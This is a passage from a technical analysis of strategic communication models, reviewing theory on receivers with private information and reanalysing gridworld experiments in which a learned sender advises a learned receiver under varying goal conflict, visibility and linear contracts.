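Moreno de Barreda separates two effects of the signal. The information effect, shown in the example, is that the signal pulls the receiver's action towards the true state, so an exaggerated claim overshoots by less. The pull is stronger after a vague message because the receiver then relies more on its signal, which makes vague messages more attractive to the sender.

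The risk effect works the other way and favours precise messages. The sender no longer knows exactly how the receiver will respond to a message, and with squared losses that uncertainty raises the sender's expected loss. A precise message reduces the uncertainty because the receiver's own signal then changes the action less.

Moreno de Barreda proves that the information effect can end communication entirely when the state can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the receiver's signal has symmetric errors. For any such signal, there are biases below ¼ at which the sender can convey nothing, although it could have conveyed something to an uninformed receiver. For any bias, however small, a sufficiently precise signal prevents all communication.

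At b = 0.05, an uninformed receiver can learn which of three intervals the state is in. If the receiver also gets a signal with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries between the intervals move from 0.133 and 0.467 to 0.086 and 0.39, which makes the widest interval wider. This shift raises the receiver's loss by 0.0054, while the signal itself lowers it by 0.0051, so the loss rises slightly, from 0.0159 to 0.0162.

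As the receiver's signal improves, the number of intervals drops to two at a standard deviation of about 0.19, where the receiver is worst off. Once the standard deviation falls below about 0.17, the receiver does better than it would with no signal. Communication stops at about 0.09, but by then the receiver can do well alone. As in the letter game, the receiver does badly with information of middling quality, though the harm here is much smaller than in the three-state example.

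The receiver would sometimes gain if it could credibly promise not to look at its signal. But once the message has arrived, looking can only help, so the sender has no reason to believe the promise. Charging the receiver for the signal may make communication worse. When b is between 1/12 and ¼, there is a range of prices at which the receiver buys the signal only after the vaguer of two messages. The sender then has an extra reason to be vague, and communicates less than it would if the signal were free.

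#### When the receiver's information does less harm

*Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014) studies a receiver that knows only whether the state is above or below a private threshold. This knowledge makes the receiver less sensitive to advice, and the sender responds with advice that the receiver considers more biased. At some thresholds, the receiver ends up worse off than if it knew nothing. In Lai's examples with moderate bias, however, a receiver that does not yet know its threshold still benefits from access to the information.

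Moreno de Barreda also discusses a model by Ishida and Shimizu in which each agent has an imperfect signal about a yes-or-no question, and their preferences differ only when they are uncertain about the answer. If both agents are equally well informed, the sender cannot convey anything, because its message matters only when it contradicts the receiver's signal, and that contradiction creates the uncertainty that makes their preferences differ.

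Her result depends on how much the sender dislikes risk. If the sender's loss grows with the sixth power of its error instead of the square, giving the receiver a noisy signal allows some communication even at a bias of ¼, where an uninformed receiver would learn nothing from the sender. The sender still reveals very little, only whether the state is below 0.012.

Moreno de Barreda's result concerns receiver information that substitutes for the sender's. The benefits are larger in older models that she reviews. In one by Watson, the two agents hold complementary pieces of information. The sender cannot tell which action it would prefer without knowing the receiver's piece, so it does best to tell the truth. In another, by Olszewski, the sender wants to appear honest, and the receiver can use its own information to check what the sender says.

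The effect of the receiver's own information also depends on the kind of message. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study senders that can prove their claims and senders whose payoff falls when they lie. They find that better outside information can leave the receiver worse off if proving a claim lowers the sender's payoff, because the sender then discloses less. This does not happen if the sender's payoff falls for hiding or falsifying information instead.

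### Learning what the receiver knows

The professor must know q to do this calculation. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) ask in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* how a sender could manage without knowing anything about the receiver's source except how many different signals it can give. Their example is an online marketplace whose customers also read a review site. The marketplace knows the product's quality and sees whether each customer buys, but it doesn't know what the customer has read.

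In each round, the sender commits to a new signalling policy, and the receiver combines the message with its private signal to pick one of two actions. The sender doesn't see the private signal, but it can infer the private source from the receiver's action and the state, both of which it knows.

Suppose the professor in the letter game tries letters of increasing strength x and records how often the recruiter hires strong students. The hiring rate is zero at first. At x = 1 − q it jumps to q, because the recruiter starts hiring students with a good test. At x = q it jumps to 1, because the recruiter starts hiring those with a bad test as well. The positions of the jumps show how strong a letter has to be, and their sizes show how often each test result occurs.

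With many states and private signals, the number of distinct patterns of response can be very large, so Vurankaya and Topcu avoid learning them one at a time. Their method picks a random line through the space of possible beliefs and searches along it for jumps, of which there is at most one for each private signal, by repeatedly halving the range in which a jump could lie. The sender then commits to a policy that leaves a margin for error at every estimated threshold, as Li and Lin's sender does.

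Compared with a sender that knew the private source from the start, the sender's total shortfall provably grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Li and Lin's sender could catch up much faster, but it had to learn only the initial beliefs of a receiver with no other information. The time needed to compute the final policy can also grow exponentially with the number of states and private signals.

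The guarantee assumes that the private source never changes and that the receiver always responds correctly to the announced policy. It would not cover a receiver that is still learning to interpret its own observations, or one whose observations improve as it explores.

A small error by the professor about q can greatly change the recruiter's reward. At q = 0.72, the professor earns 0.476 from its best policy and 0.463 if it keeps writing glowing letters for all the strong students, which is its best policy when q is below 0.707. The recruiter earns 0.053 under the first policy and 0.204 under the second. A learning professor would need precise estimates to tell the two apart, so chance during training could decide whether the joint reward is 0.529 or 0.667.

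#### A test with trained agents

Lin and colleagues varied what a learning receiver could see in a grid task where the sender can see everything. The sender wants the receiver to reach a red apple, and the receiver wants to reach a green one. Each apple reappears at a random place after the receiver collects it. At each of the 50 steps in an episode, each agent loses reward in proportion to the receiver's distance from the apple that agent wants.

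A sender and a receiver were trained on a three-by-three map under three conditions. The receiver saw nothing, saw only its own position, or saw both its own position and the green apple's. The sender used the signalling gradient with obedience constraints in all three conditions, and the sender's payoff fell as the receiver saw more.

This result agrees with the theory for information that both agents share, because the sender in this task knows what the receiver observes. But the experiment cannot show which of three changes was responsible. A receiver that sees both itself and the green apple can earn more alone, can tell when a message would mislead it, and has almost nothing left to learn. At most, the sender might influence which of several equally short routes the receiver takes.

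The theory predicts a steady decline in the sender's payoff only if the sender can adapt its messages to what the receiver sees. Sreenivas and Larson's sender could work out which grid cells the receiver can see, but its policy is a single probability p that applies whether or not the receiver can see an apple. The sender is therefore closer to a professor who has to write one set of letters for all recruiters, whether the test results they hold are good or bad.

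## The gridworld experiment that varies conflict and visibility

The letter game has one decision per student and a fixed conflict between the agents. Sreenivas and Larson's second experiment is a longer task in which they vary how far the agents' goals diverge and how much the receiver can see for itself.

### Apples, diamonds and two levels of sight

The world is a 10-by-10 grid that contains the receiver, one apple and one diamond. When the receiver collects an object, another of the same kind appears in a new place. The sender sees the whole grid but cannot move.

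The receiver sees only the cells within v steps of its own position in each direction, diagonals included. With poor sight (v = 1), it sees a 3 by 3 block, less than a tenth of the grid. With good sight (v = 5), the block is 11 by 11, although the edges of the grid cut off part of it. Sreenivas and Larson say that about half of the grid is visible in this case, but counting the cells gives an average of 64% for a receiver at a random position.

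The receiver values only apples, and the sender earns cos θ for an apple and sin θ for a diamond. Sreenivas and Larson tested θ at 0°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90° and 180°. At 30°, the sender earns 0.87 for an apple and 0.5 for a diamond, and at 60° these values are reversed.

Before each episode, the sender chooses its commitment probability p from six values between 0 and 1, then recommends a move at every step. It learns with a bandit algorithm, and the share of episodes in which it picks p at random falls from 100% to 5% over the first three-quarters of training.

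The receiver learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small. It learns only whether to follow the sender's advice at each step. If it doesn't follow the advice, a fixed rule moves it towards the nearest visible apple, or at random if no apple is in sight. The receiver therefore cannot learn its own routes or choose to do the opposite of what the sender recommends.

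Sreenivas and Larson trained each pair for 2,000 episodes, tested it on another 100 and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

### Better sight moves reward to the receiver

The table shows the average reward per episode. Sreenivas and Larson report the two agents' rewards separately, and the joint reward is calculated here by adding them.

| θ | Receiver, poor sight | Receiver, good sight | Sender, poor sight | Sender, good sight | Joint reward, poor sight (calculated) | Joint reward, good sight (calculated) |
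|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 107.4 | 107.3 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 43.3 | 49.4 | 18.2 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 35.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 41.4 | 31.9 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 31.8 | −35.4 | −74.8 | −41.6 | −43.0 |

Visibility largely determines which agent loses more reward from the conflict. With poor sight, the sender's reward barely falls between 0° and 90°, while the receiver's drops from 53.7 to below zero. With good sight, the receiver still earns 35.3 at 90°, while the sender's reward falls below zero.

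At 60°, good sight raises the receiver's reward by 32.3 and lowers the sender's by 31.2, so the joint reward hardly changes. But the receiver goes from collecting 31 apples and 62 diamonds per episode with poor sight to 65 apples and 8 diamonds with good sight. It collects fewer objects in total when it sees well, but more of them are apples, which are worth 1.5 each to the pair at this angle, compared with 0.87 for a diamond. The smaller total and the higher average value nearly cancel.

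They don't cancel at 90°, where apples and diamonds are worth the same to the pair and only the total number of objects matters. The receiver collects 83 objects with poor sight and 74 with good sight, and the joint reward is 9.5 lower with good sight. A receiver that ignores the sender's advice and goes after apples misses diamonds worth just as much to the pair.

#### A rerun with a stronger receiver

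Sreenivas and Larson repeated the experiment using 20 trials and a better fallback rule for the receiver. The new rule, breadth-first search, finds the shortest route to the nearest visible apple and explores the grid more systematically when no apple is in sight. On its own, this receiver earns −11.1 with poor sight and 22.3 with good sight, compared with −20.8 and 11.7 for the original receiver.

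The next table gives the change in each reward when the receiver's sight goes from poor to good, calculated from the reported averages.

| θ | Receiver, original | Sender, original | Joint, original | Receiver, rerun | Sender, rerun | Joint, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | +3.4 | −7.3 | −3.9 | +1.0 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| 45° | +13.4 | −17.3 | −4.0 | +3.2 | −10.4 | −7.3 |
| 60° | +32.3 | −31.2 | +1.1 | +26.1 | −19.1 | +7.0 |
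| 90° | +41.6 | −51.1 | −9.5 | +34.9 | −28.0 | +6.9 |
| 180° | +38.1 | −39.5 | −1.4 | +33.7 | −32.8 | +0.9 |

The receiver gains and the sender loses in every row of both experiments. The joint reward is less consistent. At 90°, it fell by 9.5 in the original experiment but rose by 6.9 in the rerun. The fall is too large to attribute to differences between seeds. The rise is less certain because the sender's reward with poor sight varied widely across trials, with a standard deviation of 14.7.

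The stronger receiver did slightly worse when the agents had identical goals (0°). With poor sight, each agent earned 48.5 in the rerun, down from 53.7, and the receiver collected 71 apples instead of 75. Every recommendation is honest at 0°, so a receiver that always followed the advice would have done equally well in both experiments. The stronger receiver may have had less incentive to learn to follow the advice, because its good fallback meant it lost less by ignoring it.

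### How much the messages add

Two pairs can earn the same joint reward but gain different amounts from messages. To calculate the joint gain, we need to know what both agents earn when the receiver acts alone. Sreenivas and Larson report only the receiver's reward in that case. At 0° the sender's reward is the same as the receiver's, so we can calculate the joint gain exactly. It is 107.4 + 2 × 20.8 = 149 with poor sight and 107.3 − 2 × 11.7 = 84 with good sight. Messages add much less when the receiver can see well, because it finds many apples without them.

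At the other angles, the reported figures show only the receiver's gain over its outside option:

| θ | Receiver's gain from messages, poor sight (calculated) | Receiver's gain from messages, good sight (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| 30° | 66.1 | 37.0 |
| 45° | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| 60° | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| 90° | 14.6 | 23.7 |
| 180° | 14.6 | 20.1 |

At 60° the messages are worth almost exactly the same to the receiver whether it sees well or badly. Good sight raises its reward by 32 because it raises its outside option by 32. At smaller angles, a receiver with poor sight gains more from the sender than one with good sight, since the advice is useful and it has little other information. From 90° upwards, the receiver with good sight gains more, probably because it can ignore the advice whenever it sees an apple.

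#### An estimate of the sender's gain

The object counts allow a rough estimate of what the sender would earn without messages. In the original experiment, the receiver's average reward is always 20 to 21.5 lower than the number of apples it collects, and the sender's rewards include the same deduction. Sreenivas and Larson do not mention a penalty, but the figures closely fit a deduction of 25 per episode, reduced by 0.05 for every object collected. A 500-step episode would produce this if the agent lost 0.05 on each step when it collected nothing.

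If so, the original receiver collects about 4 apples per episode on its own with poor sight and about 35 with good sight. If it also picks up 0 to 10 diamonds by accident, then at 60° and without messages, the sender would earn between −23 and −14 when the receiver sees badly and between −6 and 3 when it sees well. With messages, the sender earns 49.4 when the receiver sees badly and 18.2 when it sees well, so it gains in both cases. Adding the receiver's gain of about 32 gives a joint gain of roughly 100 with poor sight and 50 with good sight.

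The same estimate suggests that both agents gain from the messages at every angle up to 90°. So good sight leaves the joint reward about the same, but it cuts the joint gain from messages roughly in half at 60° and nearly in half at 0°.

### Testing the formula for honesty

Sreenivas and Larson's formula for p_min gives the lowest commitment probability at which a receiver that follows all of the advice earns at least its outside option. Checking the formula requires V_RS, the receiver's reward from following entirely selfish advice, which they do not report for the gridworld.

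The results with poor sight give an estimate of V_RS, because the sender typically learned p = 0 there. At 60°, for example, the receiver earned 11.0, which may be a little higher than V_RS because the receiver could ignore some of the advice. Swapping the roles of the two objects gives a second estimate. The best policy for an agent at 60° is the mirror image of the best policy for an agent at 30°, so an agent at 60° should collect about as many apples as the receiver at 30° collected diamonds, which gives 7.4. The two estimates are close, which suggests that a receiver with poor sight followed nearly all of the selfish advice.

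With good sight, the outside option is 11.7 and V_RR, the reward from following entirely honest advice, is 53.7. The formula then predicts the following:

| θ | Estimated V_RS | Predicted p | Receiver's reward at that p | Receiver's actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45 | 0 | 45 | 48.6 |
| 45° | 33 | 0 | 33 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 7 to 11 | 0 to 0.1 | 12 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −17 to −6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 12 | 35.3 |
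| 180° | −25 to −6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 12 | 31.8 |

(The lower estimate at 180° assumes that the receiver collects nothing.)

According to the formula, the sender should give purely selfish advice up to about 60° and become more honest as the conflict grows further. Sreenivas and Larson found the opposite. Below 90°, the sender chose higher values of p when the receiver had good sight than when it had poor sight, and lower values as the conflict grew. At 60° the receiver earned nearly four times its outside option, although the formula implies that it should have earned barely more than that option.

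When the receiver sees poorly, the prediction is correct. The receiver's outside option of −20.8 is so low that selfish advice is better than no advice at nearly every angle, and the sender did learn to be selfish. The formula therefore works only when the receiver depends on the sender.

### Accepting some of the advice

The likely reason for the failure is that the formula treats the receiver's choice as all or nothing, while the receiver in the experiment decides at every step whether to follow. The same limitation appeared in the case of the recruiter with two kinds of post.

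Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, compare these two kinds of choice. In their example, an established firm advises a possible competitor about a market that is easy to enter with probability 0.3 and hard otherwise. The competitor can enter, stay out or propose a partnership. The firm earns 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 from a partnership and −1 if it enters.

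Suppose first that the competitor has to accept or reject the firm's signalling policy before it hears any advice. The firm's best policy is to recommend staying out whenever the market is hard, and entering half the time when it is easy. The occasional recommendation to enter an easy market makes the policy worth accepting for the competitor, and the firm earns 0.7 on average.

If the competitor can instead respond to each recommendation, the policy no longer works. A competitor that hears "stay out" would rather propose a partnership, because it loses nothing by doing so in a hard market and gains in an easy one. The firm then has to give better advice and can earn at most 0.55. Celli and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily large in other games. They note that a receiver might stick to its original acceptance because of a contract or to protect its reputation, but the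 gridworld receiver has neither reason.

A gridworld receiver with good sight can follow the advice only while it sees no apple, and go to collect an apple as soon as one appears. Selfish advice then achieves much less than is assumed in the formula, because a receiver heading for a diamond may turn away before reaching it.

This would also explain why the sender becomes less honest as the conflict grows. If the sender can't reliably lead the receiver to diamonds, its next best option may be to lead the receiver quickly to apples. At 30° an apple is worth 0.87 to the sender, so honest advice gives it a high reward. At 60° an apple is worth only 0.5, and at 90° it is worth nothing.

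#### Mixed advice sends the receiver back and forth

The formula has another weakness, which matters at 90° and above. It assumes that a receiver with p = 0.4 gets 40% of the reward from honest advice plus 60% of the reward from selfish advice. That would be true if the sender chose one policy at the start of an episode and kept to it, but in the experiment the sender chooses again at random at every step.

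Suppose an apple is four cells to the receiver's left and a diamond is four cells to its right. With p = 0.5, a receiver that follows every recommendation keeps changing direction and takes 16 steps on average to reach either object, instead of 4. With p = 0.4, it reaches the apple first only 16% of the time and takes about 13 steps on average to reach either object. Following every recommendation would therefore be worthwhile only at a much higher p than the formula suggests. Neither agent benefits from the wasted steps, so the sender also has a reason to avoid values of p near 0.5.

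#### The sender may not have found its best policy

The object counts also suggest that learning was incomplete. If the sender at 60° had always been honest and the receiver had followed its advice as closely as it did at 0°, the sender would have earned 19.7 instead of the 18.2 it earned with good sight, and the receiver would have earned 53.7 instead of 43.3. By the same calculation, both agents would also have earned more from full honesty at 30° and 45°.

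Honesty may not have been the sender's best choice, either. The mix of apples and diamonds that the receiver with good sight collected at 90° would have been worth 22.5 to the sender at 60°. A bandit that explores while the receiver is still learning may evaluate a policy by an inexperienced receiver's response to it, which could have led the sender to settle on a poor value of p.

Step-by-step refusal and incomplete learning could both have contributed to the mismatch with the formula. One could separate them by fixing p at each of its six values and training a new receiver for each. If the sender earned most at the p it had chosen for itself, that could rule out incomplete learning. Requiring the receiver to follow either all of the advice or none of it would test the formula under its own assumptions.

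A more accurate formula would have to describe the receiver's choice at each step, which is difficult because following advice now affects the reward the receiver can get later. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) offers one approach, in which the sender attaches a promise about the receiver's future reward to each recommendation. If the sender always keeps its promises, the receiver can decide whether to obey using only the current step and the promise. But both agents in that model know the current state, and the sender just has some extra information, whereas the gridworld receiver may not know where anything is.

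*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sender can efficiently compute its best policy against a receiver that cares only about its immediate reward. Against a far-sighted receiver, even finding an approximately best policy is NP-hard. Sreenivas and Larson avoid this problem by limiting the sender to a single number.

### The compromise the sender cannot recommend

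Adding the two agents' reward vectors gives a vector at an angle of θ/2, halfway between them. So the policy that maximises the joint reward at θ = 60° is the one a single agent with an angle of 30° would choose. It mostly collects apples but picks up a diamond when one is close.

The gridworld sender can't recommend this policy at 60°. It can recommend only the receiver's best move, which would ignore a diamond one step away, or the sender's own best move, which often means passing up a nearby apple for a diamond. Alternating between the two at random is not a sensible compromise.

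The results at 30° with poor sight show roughly what the pair is missing. The sender at that angle typically recommended its own favourite moves, and the receiver mostly followed them. If the receiver collected the same objects when the sender's angle was 60°, the rewards would be as follows:

| Outcome at θ = 60° | Receiver | Sender | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result, poor sight | 11.0 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
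| Actual result, good sight | 43.3 | 18.2 | 61.5 |
| Receiver follows fully honest advice | 53.7 | 19.7 | 73.4 |
| Receiver follows the compromise | 45.2 | 36.5 | 81.7 |

The compromise would give the pair about 20 more than it actually earned at either level of sight. With good sight, it would double the sender's reward and slightly raise the receiver's. With poor sight, it would raise the receiver's reward by 34 but lower the sender's by 13, so a sender that cares only about its own reward would not choose it.

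At 90°, the corresponding compromise is to treat apples and diamonds alike. The objects that the receiver collected at 45° with poor sight would give a joint reward of 58.3 at 90°, where the actual joint reward was 41.4 with poor sight and 31.9 with good sight. Such estimates are probably slight underestimates of the best joint reward, since the receiver did not follow the advice perfectly.

The small effect of visibility on the joint reward may therefore depend on this restricted choice of advice. Poor sight leads the receiver towards the sender's favourite policy, and good sight leads it towards its own favourite. At 60° the pair happened to earn similar amounts at the two levels of sight, both well below what the compromise would earn. A sender that could recommend the compromise might gain from doing so only when the receiver sees well enough to refuse selfish advice. Better sight would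 then raise both the joint reward and the receiver's share of it.

Changing the sender's goal would not solve the problem. A designer can train a sender on the sum of both agents' rewards, as Lin and colleagues point out, but in this gridworld that sender would still have to choose a value of p. At 60° it would probably choose full honesty, for a joint reward of about 73, and still could not recommend the compromise.

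The value of a compromise also depends on the map, which the angle θ does not measure. Lin and colleagues observe that the conflict of interest in their own grid task grows with map size. When the two agents' targets are close together, the receiver can visit both with little extra walking. On a large map, each visit to one target uses steps the receiver could have used to reach the other. The same angle could therefore produce a milder conflict on a grid smaller than 10 by 10, or on one with more objects.

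### Why the receiver gains from an opposed sender

At 180° the sender loses 1 for every apple the receiver collects, so the apples cancel out of the joint reward. This leaves only a penalty of about 21 that each agent appears to incur. The joint reward is therefore close to −42 whatever the receiver does, and its stability at this angle is not evidence of how well the agents communicate.

The receiver still does better with the opposed sender than alone, by 14.6 when it sees poorly and 20.1 when it sees well. By the earlier estimate of penalties, the sender earns about 7 less than it would without messages in the first case and about 17 less in the second. These losses offset almost half of the receiver's gain when it sees poorly and most of it when it sees well. The pair is slightly better off overall only because the receiver picks up more objects, which reduces the penalties in the episode.

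In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a sender in this position would reveal nothing, since any information that helps the receiver must hurt the sender. The gridworld sender cannot do this, because it has to recommend a sensible move at every step, whatever value of p it picks. Even p = 0 gives the receiver directions that depend on the objects' positions.

Such directions can help a receiver that would otherwise wander at random. With poor sight, the receiver collected 15 apples and 68 diamonds at 180°, almost the same as at 90°. The opposed sender seems to have directed it towards diamonds, perhaps because each object collected reduces the sender's penalties a little. On its way to the diamonds, the receiver crossed more of the grid than it would have by wandering, so it came within sight of more apples and could leave its route to collect them.

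The rerun supports this explanation. Its receiver explores the grid systematically when it sees no apple, so it needs the sender's directions less. Its gain from the opposed sender (180°) shrinks to 1.6 with poor sight and 1.9 with good sight. At 90° it still gains 13.1 and 14.6, respectively, so it still uses senders' messages. Most of the original gain at 180° therefore seems to come from the weak fallback rule combined with a sender that could not withhold messages.

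## Paying for information with linear contracts

At 90°, the gridworld sender gets no reward when the receiver collects an apple, so it has no reason to lead the receiver to one unless it gets a share of the receiver's reward. Sreenivas and Larson added such sharing to both of their experiments through a linear contract, under which the receiver gives the sender a fixed fraction c of its own reward.

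At the start of each episode, the sender offers a commitment probability p and a price c. The receiver can accept or reject the offer but cannot bargain. If it accepts, it gets advice at every step and keeps a fraction 1 − c of its reward. If it rejects, it pays nothing and acts alone for the whole episode.

After accepting the contract, the receiver keeps the same fraction of every reward, so the price doesn't change which actions it prefers. The contract changes only what the sender wants. In *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019), by contrast, the sender can pay or charge the receiver for following a particular recommendation, which directly affects the receiver's choice.

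### The price at which honesty pays

As before, V_RR and V_RS are the receiver's expected rewards from following entirely honest and entirely selfish advice. Let V_SR and V_SS be the sender's own rewards in the same two cases. If the receiver accepts the offer and follows the advice, the sender earns

p(V_SR + c·V_RR) + (1 − p)(V_SS + c·V_RS)

Moving from selfish to honest advice costs the sender V_SS − V_SR and brings it c(V_RR − V_RS) in extra payments. Honesty is therefore better for the sender when c is above

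ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS)

Above this threshold, the sender sets p to 1. Below it, the sender is only as honest as it needs to be to get the receiver to accept.

The price cannot exceed 1, so payment can make the sender honest only if ĉ is below 1. Rearranging the formula shows that ĉ is below 1 exactly when V_RR + V_SR is greater than V_RS + V_SS, that is, when the receiver's best policy gives the pair a higher joint reward than the sender's best policy does. At c = 1 the sender collects the entire joint reward, so it prefers whichever policy makes that reward larger.

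In the letter game, hiring only strong students and hiring everyone both give a joint reward of ⅔. So ĉ = 1, and no price below 1 makes the professor prefer honesty. The result changes with the harm that a weak hire does to the recruiter:

| Recruiter's loss from a weak hire | ĉ | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with honest letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 1 | ⅔ |
| 1 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
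| 2 | ½ | ½ | ⅔ |

In the bottom row, a contract can help both agents. At a price of 0.6, the professor writes honest letters and earns 0.53 instead of 0.50, while the recruiter earns 0.13 instead of 0. But the professor makes the offer and would earn even more at a price just below 1, which would leave the recruiter with almost nothing.

Sreenivas and Larson tested contracts in the original game, where ĉ = 1. The professor's average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.55 and the recruiter's fell from 0.06 to 0.02. The professor had little to gain, since its best policy already left the recruiter with almost nothing. The comparison is also imperfect because the professor may have had a coarser choice of policies than before. Sreenivas and Larson report 108 possible offers, but the steps they describe would give 378.

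The recruiter learned to accept nearly every offer and accepted high-priced offers more often than low-priced ones. Sreenivas and Larson suggest that a high price shifts risk to the professor. At a price of 0.8, for instance, the recruiter loses 0.2 instead of 1 on a bad hire, so it loses less from its mistakes while learning.

### Estimating the threshold in the gridworld

Sreenivas and Larson do not report ĉ for the gridworld, but it can be estimated from their results. Without contracts, senders paired with a poorly sighted receiver usually gave selfish advice, so those results approximate V_SS and V_RS. The results at 0° give the receiver's value under honest advice, which is 53.7, from about 75 apples and 4 diamonds. V_SR is what those objects would be worth to the sender at each angle, minus the apparent penalty of about 21 per episode.

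| θ | Joint reward, selfish advice (estimated) | Joint reward, honest advice (estimated) | ĉ (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 95.6 | 99.4 | 0.55 |
| 45° | 82.8 | 88.3 | 0.73 |
| 60° | 60.4 | 73.4 | 0.69 |
| 90° | 41.4 | 36.5 | 1.08 |

Below 90°, an apple is worth more to the pair than a diamond, so honest advice gives the higher total and a payment could induce it. At 90° they are worth the same and the agents' favourite policies are mirror images, so the true threshold should be exactly 1. The estimate is a little higher because receivers picked up some extra apples while following selfish advice. The figure for 30° is the least certain because it is one small difference divided by another.

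#### What the receiver should be willing to pay

Sreenivas and Larson set the receiver's outside option to zero when they derive ĉ. In the gridworld, the outside option depends on how well the receiver sees and limits the price.

A receiver with good sight earns 11.7 alone and 53.7 with honest advice, so it should reject any price above 0.78. The sender could set prices only in steps of 0.2, so the highest price it could expect the receiver to accept was 0.6. A receiver with poor sight earns −20.8 alone, so it should accept even a price of 1, which leaves it with zero.

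The learned prices fit these limits. Below 90°, senders typically charged 0.8 or more when the receiver saw poorly. When the receiver saw well and the agents' goals were reasonably close, senders charged about 0.6 and promised full honesty.

With poor sight, a price of 0.8 is above the estimated threshold at 30°, 45° and 60°, so the sender should have been honest, but the receiver's results suggest that it often wasn't. At 60° the receiver collected 46 apples and 31 diamonds on average, roughly halfway between the results of selfish and honest advice. The standard deviation of the apple count across trials rose from 0.7 without contracts to 12 with them, so different pairs probably settled on different policies. At this price, the sender would earn about 63 from honest advice and 58 from selfish advice. That is a small difference for a bandit to detect, although the choice changes the pair's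 combined reward by 13.

With good sight, a price of 0.6 is above the threshold at 30° but below it at 45° and 60°, where the sender should have preferred selfish advice. The price itself may have forced the sender to be more honest. To keep 11.7 after paying 60% of its reward, the receiver must earn 29 before payment, which at 60° requires p to be at least about 0.43. The real threshold is also lower if the receiver stops following selfish advice when it sees an apple, because that advice is then worth less than V_SS to the sender.

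#### A share of a loss

With a poorly sighted receiver at 180°, the sender typically offered selfish advice for free. Sreenivas and Larson attribute this to the receiver having learned that the advice was worthless to it. Another, simpler reason not to charge is that the receiver's total reward was negative, so taking a share of it would have transferred reward from the sender to the receiver.

For the same reason, a receiver may accept an offer without valuing the advice. At a price of 0.8, a poorly sighted receiver that ignored every recommendation would lose only 4.2 per episode instead of 20.8, because the sender would bear the rest of the loss.

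### The sender gains, but the pair loses

The table shows how contracts changed the average rewards in the main experiment, calculated from the results with and without them.

| θ | Receiver, poor sight | Sender, poor sight | Joint, poor sight | Receiver, good sight | Sender, good sight | Joint, good sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −47.4 | +24.8 | −22.6 | −33.5 | +27.3 | −6.3 |
| 30° | −41.8 | +32.8 | −9.0 | −31.2 | +27.5 | −3.7 |
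| 45° | −27.7 | +19.7 | −8.0 | −25.8 | +24.5 | −1.3 |
| 60° | −7.2 | +1.1 | −6.1 | −19.7 | +15.9 | −3.9 |
| 90° | +2.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 | −15.2 | +9.9 | −5.3 |
| 180° | −2.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −20.6 | +19.8 | −0.8 |

The sender gained in 11 of the 12 settings and the receiver lost in 11, but the joint reward fell in all 12. Sreenivas and Larson describe the result as a loss of fairness, since the sender extracts much of the receiver's surplus. They do not discuss the fall in joint reward.

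The receiver still did better than it would have alone, except at 180° with good sight, where it earned 11.3 instead of 11.7.

Contracts also make the receiver's sight matter when the agents have identical goals (0°). Without contracts, the receiver earned 53.7 whether it saw well or badly, because it got honest advice without paying. With contracts, it earned 20.1 with good sight and 6.3 with poor sight, because a receiver that can manage without advice can refuse a high price.

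In the rerun with the stronger receiver, contracts helped the sender in only 6 of 12 settings. The receiver did worse in 11, and the joint reward also fell in 11, by 12 on average compared with 6.5 in the main experiment. The joint reward rose only at 180° with poor sight, by 2.8. With good sight, this receiver earns 22.3 alone, so it should reject even a price of 0.6. Sreenivas and Larson note that the stronger receiver tended to refuse exploitative offers and to keep a larger share of the total.

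### Why the joint reward fell

The receiver must have collected fewer or less valuable objects under contracts, because the payment itself cannot lower the total. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves that a linear contract leaves the total unchanged as long as the agents' actions stay the same. The gridworld results are consistent with this. At 30° with poor sight, for example, the objects the receiver collected under contracts were worth 86.5 to the pair, and the two rewards after payment also added up to 86.5.

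Fully trained agents should not have lost joint reward in this way. According to the theory behind ĉ, a price makes the sender more honest only when honesty is better for the pair. The sender can also offer its advice for free, as it would without contracts. Yet at 90° with poor sight, the sender earned 12.9 less with contracts than without them.

#### Rejected offers

Rejected offers could explain much of the loss. The evidence is clearest at 0°, where honest and selfish advice are identical, so the sender's choice of p cannot matter. There, the receiver with poor sight collected 64 apples instead of 75. It collects about 4 on its own, so rejecting 15% of offers would account for the difference.

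| Setting at θ = 0° | Assumed price | Assumed rejections | Predicted rewards (receiver, sender) | Actual rewards (receiver, sender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sight | 0.8 | 15% | 6.0, 79.1 | 6.3, 78.5 |
| Good sight | 0.6 | 7% | 20.8, 80.7 | 20.1, 81.0 |

The fit is close, but it does not prove that receivers rejected these offers, because a receiver that accepted and then ignored some of the advice would also collect fewer apples. Rejections would also explain why the loss at 0° was smaller with good sight, since a receiver that sees well does better alone.

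#### More to learn in the same time

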